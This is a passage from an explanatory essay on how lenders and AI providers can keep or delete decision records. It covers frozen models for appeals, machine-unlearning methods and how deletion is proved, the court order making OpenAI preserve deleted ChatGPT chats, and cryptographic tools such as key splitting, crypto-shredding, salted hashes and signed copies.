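Even without such an order, an ordinary update can undermine an appeal. Suppose an applicant earns €38,000 and has saved €24,000. In January the lender uses the formula from the earlier example, 2 × income + 1 × savings, with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 10. The software misreads her savings as €4,000, so she scores 8 and the lender refuses her. In March the lender deletes some former customers' data and retrains the model, which changes the weights to 1.9 and 1.05.

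In August she proves that her savings were misread. With the correct savings, the January model gives her a score of exactly 10, so she should have got the loan. The current model gives her 9.74. A reviewer who has only the current model would wrongly conclude that the mistake made no difference.

What can be done for her, and for others with an interest in the model, depends on what the lender kept:

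| What the lender kept | Her appeal | An audit for discrimination | A former customer who asked for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The January model, frozen, with inputs and outputs | The reviewer reruns it with the right savings | The auditor can compare groups and change one input at a time to find the cause | His influence survives in a copy that makes no new decisions |
| Inputs and outputs only | She can prove the misreading, but often not that it changed the result | The auditor can compare groups but can't test the cause | His influence is gone if the lender retrained without his data |
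| Nothing | She has only her own documents | Nobody can audit past decisions | He gets the fullest deletion, but nobody can check it |

An applicant can contest a decision using only its inputs and outputs if the formula is simple and the record shows the points for each input. A reviewer can work out from "Savings €4,000, 0.4 points" that another €20,000 would have added two points. In a neural network, the effect of her savings may depend on her income and all her other inputs, so the reviewer needs the model. California's rule that hiring data be kept for four years doesn't cover the model, so auditors have the same problem.

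The lender can't reliably rebuild the January model later either. It would need the rows it has deleted, and Bogen and colleagues note that even retraining on the same data can produce a model with significantly different outputs. To keep the old model, the lender has to save a copy before the update.

The former customer's objection is reasonable, because a frozen copy creates a new risk for him in particular. Sarmasarkar and co-authors mention earlier work that reconstructed deleted records by comparing a model before and after unlearning. In the first example, anyone who sees both the old figures (20 defaults among 100 borrowers) and the new ones (19 among 99) can tell that the deleted borrower defaulted. Reconstruction is much harder when a model has many weights and much has changed between versions, but people who use the new model still shouldn't have access to the old one.

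Restriction of processing fits this well. The lender could lock the old version, use it only for challenges and audits, and delete it once the time for legal claims has run out. The EDPB accepts that an internal model accessible only to employees may need less testing than a public one, so a locked copy could more easily qualify as anonymous. Storage isn't a serious obstacle. A lender that retrains monthly and keeps each version for four years has 48 versions, which would take up about 670 gigabytes even if each had seven billion weights at two bytes per weight.

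For models that decide on loans and jobs, freezing the model seems worth the small remaining risk to people who asked for their data to be deleted. The case for freezing is weaker if the model can reproduce personal details, or if nobody can still challenge its decisions.

### What a provider must keep to prove a deletion

Some ways of removing data require the very data that the person wanted gone:

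| Method | Does the company need the deleted data? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | No | All the remaining data |
| Sharded training | No | The remaining data in the affected shard and the saved earlier models |
| Many approximate methods | Yes, until unlearning is finished | The current model, and often the remaining data |
| Unlearning from a stored summary | No | The remaining data and a summary of training |
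| The check on the models' internal processing | Yes | The old and new models, and some remaining data for comparison |

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that companies often collect deletion requests and process them together. They may therefore keep data for months after someone asks for erasure, just to unlearn it. Because "we cannot unlearn from nothing", their method stores one summary instead of the data. This summary, saved at the end of training, is the total direction in which all the data would push the weights. Later, the company calculates the same total for the remaining data and subtracts it. This leaves the push from the deleted data, and the method starts by moving the weights the opposite way. On a language model with seven billion weights, it unlearned facts about chosen people in under eight minutes.

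The company can then delete the raw data immediately, but the summary still contains some information about the borrowers. For example, if the summary changes from 20 defaults among 100 borrowers to 19 among 99 after a deletion, comparing the two shows that the deleted borrower defaulted. Newatia and colleagues argue that recovering one person's data from a large total is difficult in practice. This is plausible when the company deletes many people's data at once, but less so when it deletes one person's.

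*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that unlearning with only the model and the deleted data can't always give both a strong guarantee and a useful model, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different corrections. Suppose a model is just the median income of three customers. Incomes of €10,000, €50,000 and €90,000 give €50,000, and so do €40,000, €50,000 and €90,000. If the customer with €90,000 leaves, the median should become €30,000 in the first case and €45,000 in the second. Someone who knows only the old median and the deleted income can't tell which is right.

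Proving a deletion to an outsider requires more records than carrying it out. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) explains that with sharded training, an auditor can repeat the retraining, but only with the saved models and the dataset. The method in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) instead gives the person a cryptographic proof that her record is not in the new training set. Even this proof can't rule out a copy of the old model on another server.

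A user can't yet count on getting evidence that their data were deleted. Tiwary and Srivastava (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods for language models on four criteria: forgetting, keeping other abilities, resisting attacks that reveal whose data a model was trained on, and giving the user evidence of deletion. No method met all four. They propose adding a training stage that makes the deleted data score differently from the rest on a test the provider runs. The evidence still comes from the provider, and a model that treats deleted data specially does not behave as if it had never seen them.

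A borrower can keep her own copy of the deleted data, though, if she requests it before she asks for erasure. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, treats the data owner, the model provider and the auditor as separate parties. The borrower can give her copy to an auditor, and the lender doesn't have to keep the data. The auditor would still need the old model to compare with the new one. A refused applicant needs the same frozen version for her appeal, so one locked copy could serve both of them.

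## Sealing records instead of deleting them: the ChatGPT logs and cryptographic designs

A locked copy of an old file or model only helps if the right people can get it opened. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lock away conversations that its users had deleted. The court did this for newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright, not to help users appeal against OpenAI's decisions about them.

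### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. A dozen similar cases reached Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The newspapers wanted to show, among other things, that ChatGPT repeats their articles, and the best evidence was the log of its answers. But when a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days.

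Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would keep such chats without a court order. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

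OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that no evidence justified it. Wang had already tried to calm such fears at a hearing, where she said that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever" (Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025)).

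Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was permissible to infer that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is a weak reason to keep everyone's deleted chats, since people also delete chats about illnesses and divorces. But a judge can later end a preservation order that proves unnecessary, and can't restore chats that have been deleted.

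OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) that OpenAI stored the chats separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open them, solely to meet legal obligations. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu customers, as well as businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose requests and answers OpenAI never stores. These customers therefore had more protection than people who discussed sensitive matters such as depression on a free account.

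If a lender sends loan applications to OpenAI's model under a zero data retention agreement, OpenAI has no record of what the model received or answered. A refused applicant then depends entirely on the lender's own log.

OpenAI's general preservation duty ended on 26 September 2025, by agreement with the newspapers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep what it had already sealed, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to 89 listed web domains, wherever the user is. Most of the domain names look like those of news sites. An order limited to such a list would have been far less intrusive in May, although the newspapers would have needed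 some idea of whom to include.

Until the autumn, OpenAI was holding chats that Europeans had deleted. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only EU and national law, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims. When OpenAI publicly addressed whether the order broke the GDPR, it said that it had to follow the law but did not answer yes or no.

### Twenty million chats for the other side

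The newspapers also asked to read a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that it offered to search for the chats that involved the newspapers instead, and that Wang rejected this. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein affirmed Wang's decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats.

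These chats seem to have come from OpenAI's ordinary logs. Lightcap had said in October that the sealed chats would not go to the newspapers "at this time".

The newspapers gave their account of what followed in a July motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per chat. Wang called the result unusable, and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. Anyone who opens a sealed record for an outsider faces the same difficulty of protecting the people in it without redacting so much that it becomes unreadable.

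In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). In their July motion, the newspapers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting them after Wang's order. They say it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Neither judge appears to have ruled on the motion.

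The sample's makeup matters because OpenAI now uses the sample in its defence. Its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Replacing a million chats would hardly change that figure. At the same rate, the missing million would contain about one reproduction, and even ten times that rate would raise the total only to about 35. The newspapers' broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because nobody can count reproductions in billions of chats that no longer exist. As of mid-November, Hendrix reports, Stein had not decided whether training on the articles was lawful.

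None of this helped users contest a decision. Suppose that in June 2025 OpenAI closed a man's account over a chat he had deleted, in which he had only quoted a crime novel. The chat would have been in the sealed store, but OpenAI had announced no way for him to retrieve it. If he was European, he could have argued that answering an access request is a legal obligation too, since the right of access covers stored data. He would at least have known that the store existed, whereas SCHUFA left its archive out of the copies of data it sent people.

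Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). This criticism is fair for the ordinary logs, which OpenAI chooses to keep, but less fair for the sealed chats, which OpenAI wanted to delete.

### A store that opens for the person too

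OpenAI alone could open its store, and only a court could make it do so. A lender could give a refused applicant more control by splitting the key:

1. On the day of the refusal, the lender encrypts the decision record, removes the readable version from its systems and gives an ombudsman (an independent complaints body) a copy of the encrypted file.
2. It splits the decryption key into three shares, one each for the applicant, the ombudsman and itself. Any two shares are enough to rebuild the key.
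3. If she disputes the refusal, she and the ombudsman open the record, whether or not the lender agrees.
4. When her time to sue has run out, the holders destroy their shares.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the splitting method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The lender picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. The shares are the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. If the applicant has the first share and the ombudsman has the third, they can together calculate the slope, (22 − 12) / 2 = 5, and then the key, 12 − 5 = 7. The 12 alone is useless, because for any key there is a line through that point. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic.

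ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects the backup of its most important signing key in this way. Seven people hold shares, and any five can restore the key.

If the applicant loses her share, the lender and the ombudsman could still open her record together. But they could also open it without her, and a court could order them to do so for somebody else. She must still trust that the lender kept no readable copy at the start.

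Sealing data can disadvantage the person it is meant to protect. In 2014 guidance, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office accepted that an organisation unable to delete data could put them "beyond use", which meant locking them away, making no decisions with them and deleting them once it could. The regulator would then not require the organisation to give people access to the data, but it warned that a court might still order their release. An opponent in a lawsuit could therefore obtain a record that the person herself could not. Restriction of processing under the GDPR is better for her because she can request it so that she can use the data in her own claim.

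### Destroying the key

Key destruction, also called crypto-shredding, makes deletion reliable. The lender encrypts each application under its own key and stores the keys separately. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, and every copy of the application becomes unreadable, including those in old back-ups. Keys for 10,000 applications, at 32 bytes each, take up only 320 kilobytes. Erasing one applicant's data means overwriting a 32-byte key, whereas the Elasticsearch researchers spent most of 24 minutes restoring and rebuilding a back-up.

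Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the keys to encrypted data, is widely used. iPhones erase their storage this way, and the US standards agency NIST lists it among the accepted ways to wipe a device.

Deleting a record by destroying its encryption key fails if somebody has backed up the key along with everything else, or if an employee has pasted the loan application into an email. An attacker who saved the encrypted file might also read it decades later if the encryption turns out to be weak. A person who wants to contest a decision loses her evidence when the key is destroyed, just as she would with ordinary deletion. The method helps her indirectly, because a lender that can be sure of deleting a record on a certain date has less reason to delete it early.

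### What a fingerprint can prove

A hash can stand in for a deleted photo, and it can also serve as the fingerprint of a decision record. For a record, changing even one character must produce a completely different fingerprint. If a lender deposits the fingerprint of a refusal with an outsider in January and produces the record in August, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether the lender has altered the record since. The outsider is necessary because a lender that held the fingerprint itself could alter the record and replace the fingerprint to match.

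A fingerprint can fail to hide a record. Nobody can calculate the record from the fingerprint, but anyone can fingerprint possible records until one matches. Suppose the record contains an income in whole thousands up to €200,000, one of about 8,200 German postcodes, and whether there is an unpaid debt. That makes 200 × 8,200 × 2, or about 3.3 million possible records. An ordinary laptop can compute a million fingerprints a second, so it could try them all in under four seconds. A neighbour who knows the postcode has only 400 to try.

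New York City released the records of about 173 million taxi trips, with hashes in place of the taxis' and drivers' licence numbers. In 2014 the software developer Vijay Pandurangan noticed that there were few enough possible licence numbers to try them all, and identified the drivers within hours. The Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in a joint paper in 2019 that hashed data can be guessed this way.

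The lender can prevent this guessing by adding a salt, a long random value, to the record before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine trying a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years to test them all against a single guess at the record. This works only while the salt is secret, since anyone who gets it can go back to guessing 3.3 million records. The record's owner must also keep the salt, because without it no one can match even an intact record to its fingerprint.

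Once the record is gone, the fingerprint proves very little. It shows that the lender had some file on a certain day, but the applicant can't learn from it whether the file mentioned her namesake's debt. If she remembers the figures and still has the salt, she could try to rebuild the record, but one misplaced space would prevent a match. Even a match wouldn't show that the record was true, because a false record can be fingerprinted too.

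### A signed copy of one refusal

The lender could use these tools to delete its own copy early and still leave the loan applicant with evidence:

1. In January it writes her decision record into a file: income €28,000, her postcode, one unpaid debt reported by the credit agency, the points for each, a score of 570, a threshold of 600, the model and policy versions, and whether an employee reviewed the result. It adds a salt.
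2. It calculates the fingerprint and signs it with a private key that only the lender has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
3. It sends her the file, the salt, the fingerprint and the signature.
4. It deletes its copy of the file and the salt, and keeps the fingerprint with her application number.
5. In August she sends everything back with proof that the debt isn't hers. The lender recalculates the fingerprint, finds that it matches, and removes the 60 points it deducted. Her score is 630, so the refusal was wrong.

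The lender can't say that she invented the file, because she could not have produced its signature. If the lender uses a qualified electronic seal under the EU's electronic identification rules, courts must presume that the file is unaltered and comes from the lender. The lender's list of fingerprints also protects the lender if a thief steals its private key and signs a false approval, because that file won't match any fingerprint on the list.

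The applicant bears most of the risk of losing the record. If her phone breaks in May and she has no back-up, there may be no readable record of the refusal anywhere. The Dutch parents whose appeal files the government destroyed were in a similar position, but the government was at fault there, whereas here the system would be working as designed. People who expect to lose an argument with a bank are also unlikely to file its letters carefully. The lender bears a smaller risk, since it has to demonstrate that its decisions were lawful and would have little left to show a regulator.

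Having the copy may also be awkward for her, because a landlord could ask to see it and the signature would prove that her bad score was genuine.

| What was wrong with the refusal | Does her signed copy expose it? |
|---|---|
| The debt belonged to someone else | Yes, with proof from outside |
| The lender applied an old threshold | Yes, if she can get the dated policy |
| The model was too harsh on people with one unpaid debt | No, since that takes other borrowers' repayment histories |
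| The deduction for her postcode fell mainly on one ethnic group | Only that there was a deduction, not whom it affected |
| The employee who "reviewed" it spent eight seconds on the file | No, since the lender signs its own description of the review |

The most serious gap is in detecting unequal treatment. If the lender refuses 10,000 people a year and sends each of them a signed copy, an expert who suspects discrimination would have to find those people and hope they had kept their copies. She still couldn't calculate a refusal rate without the records of approved applicants, who have no reason to save theirs. To make that possible, the lender would have to give a regulator a table of results by group, or a sealed sample of whole records, before deleting its own copies.

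EU countries issued more than two billion signed digital COVID certificates, and a border guard could check the signature without looking anyone up in a central database. Someone who lost a certificate could get another because the health authorities still had their vaccination record, but a lender that had deleted its copy of an applicant's record would have nothing to reissue. There seems to be no published trial of signed copies for refused loans or job applications.

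Keeping signed refusals in a state-run mailbox like Denmark's Digital Post, to which public authorities send letters, could reduce the losses. A refusal stored there would survive a broken phone, but the applicant would have to trust the mailbox's operator with it.

### Regulators on hashes and ledgers

Legally, the lender may not have deleted all her data in step 4. Data protection authorities generally treat a hash of personal data as pseudonymised, so the GDPR still applies to it. The lender's list links each fingerprint to an application number, so the lender would have to justify keeping the list and eventually delete it. An outside time-stamping service that holds only the salted fingerprint may be in a better position. The Court of Justice held in September 2025, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data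 are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from them.

Authorities are more wary of append-only ledgers such as blockchains, in which each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. Altering an old entry would break every later link, so the ledger is good evidence but erasing data from it is very hard. In 2018 the CNIL advised against writing readable personal data to a blockchain and preferred cryptographic commitments (a salted hash is a simple example). It thought deleting the data and the secret values kept outside the chain could come close to erasure, but did not conclude that the two were equivalent.

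The EDPB's draft guidelines on blockchains, published for consultation in April 2025, are stricter. As a general rule, organisations should not store personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. Encrypting or hashing the data does not by itself take them outside the GDPR. Technical impossibility does not excuse an organisation from deleting data, and one that made no provision for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. This seems right for a ledger of individual refusals, because a permanent list of fingerprints with dates and application numbers would let anyone who learned an applicant's number see when a lender had turned her down.

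A lender could publish much less, just one fingerprint a day. At the end of each day it pairs up the fingerprints of that day's decisions, hashes each pair together, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. With 1,024 decisions there are ten rounds of pairing, so an applicant needs only ten other fingerprints, or 320 bytes, to show that her record was included. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets browsers check the certificates websites use to prove their identity, works the same way. If the lender later produced a different version of her refusal, it would not match the fingerprint published in January, and she could prove that with the file she had kept.
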